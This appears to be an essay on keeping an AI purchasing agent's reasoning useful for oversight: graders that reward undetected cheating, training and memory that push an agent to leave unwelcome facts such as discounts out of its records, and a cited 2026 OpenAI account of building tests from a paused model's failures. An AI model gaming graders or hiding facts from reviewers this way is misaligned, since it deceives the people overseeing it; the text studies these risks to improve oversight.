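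A grader that is given only results rewards lucky choices along with good ones, and it rewards cheating it doesn't detect. The purchasing agent's grader might be given only the price and the delivery date, so an agent that got punctual deliveries by promising B all the firm's future business would score well. Reviewers want to keep the agent's reasoning informative because it might reveal the promise. They can still read the reasoning, report the problem and have somebody fix the grader to check for such promises directly.

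OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar use of real failures. A model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught, and the company paused access to it. It then built new tests from those failures. By OpenAI's own account, models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. With this approach, people read the records to find out what went wrong, and the developer improves what the model does in a recreated situation.

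Some pressure on an agent's reasoning can remain even if no grader sees it. A firm selects for clean-looking transcripts if it trains ten versions of its agent and always keeps the one whose transcripts look cleanest. An agent's memory can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a manager rejects an order because the record mentions a salesman's discount, and the agent stores the lesson "Orders that mention discounts get rejected". The agent could then ignore discounts or leave them out of its records.

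A firm might instead train on half its records and set the other half aside for auditors. This protects the old records, which the agent wrote before the training, but not new ones, because the same retrained model writes all of them.

It works better for the firm to grade only the short reason that goes into the decision record, for example on whether it cites a delivery log, and leave the longer reasoning ungraded. Reviewers should then treat the short reason as something the agent wrote to satisfy a grader, and look for unwelcome facts in the longer text. That requires access to the raw reasoning, which firms using hosted models often don't have. Training on the short reason could also change how the model writes the longer one, so the firm would need to keep planting influences and checking whether the reasoning still mentions them.

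Using choice probabilities avoids most of this conflict. To learn that B is more punctual on urgent orders, the firm needs the options, the probability of choosing each one, the option chosen and the delivery date. It doesn't need to reward, store or read the agent's reasons, so it can leave them to the auditor.
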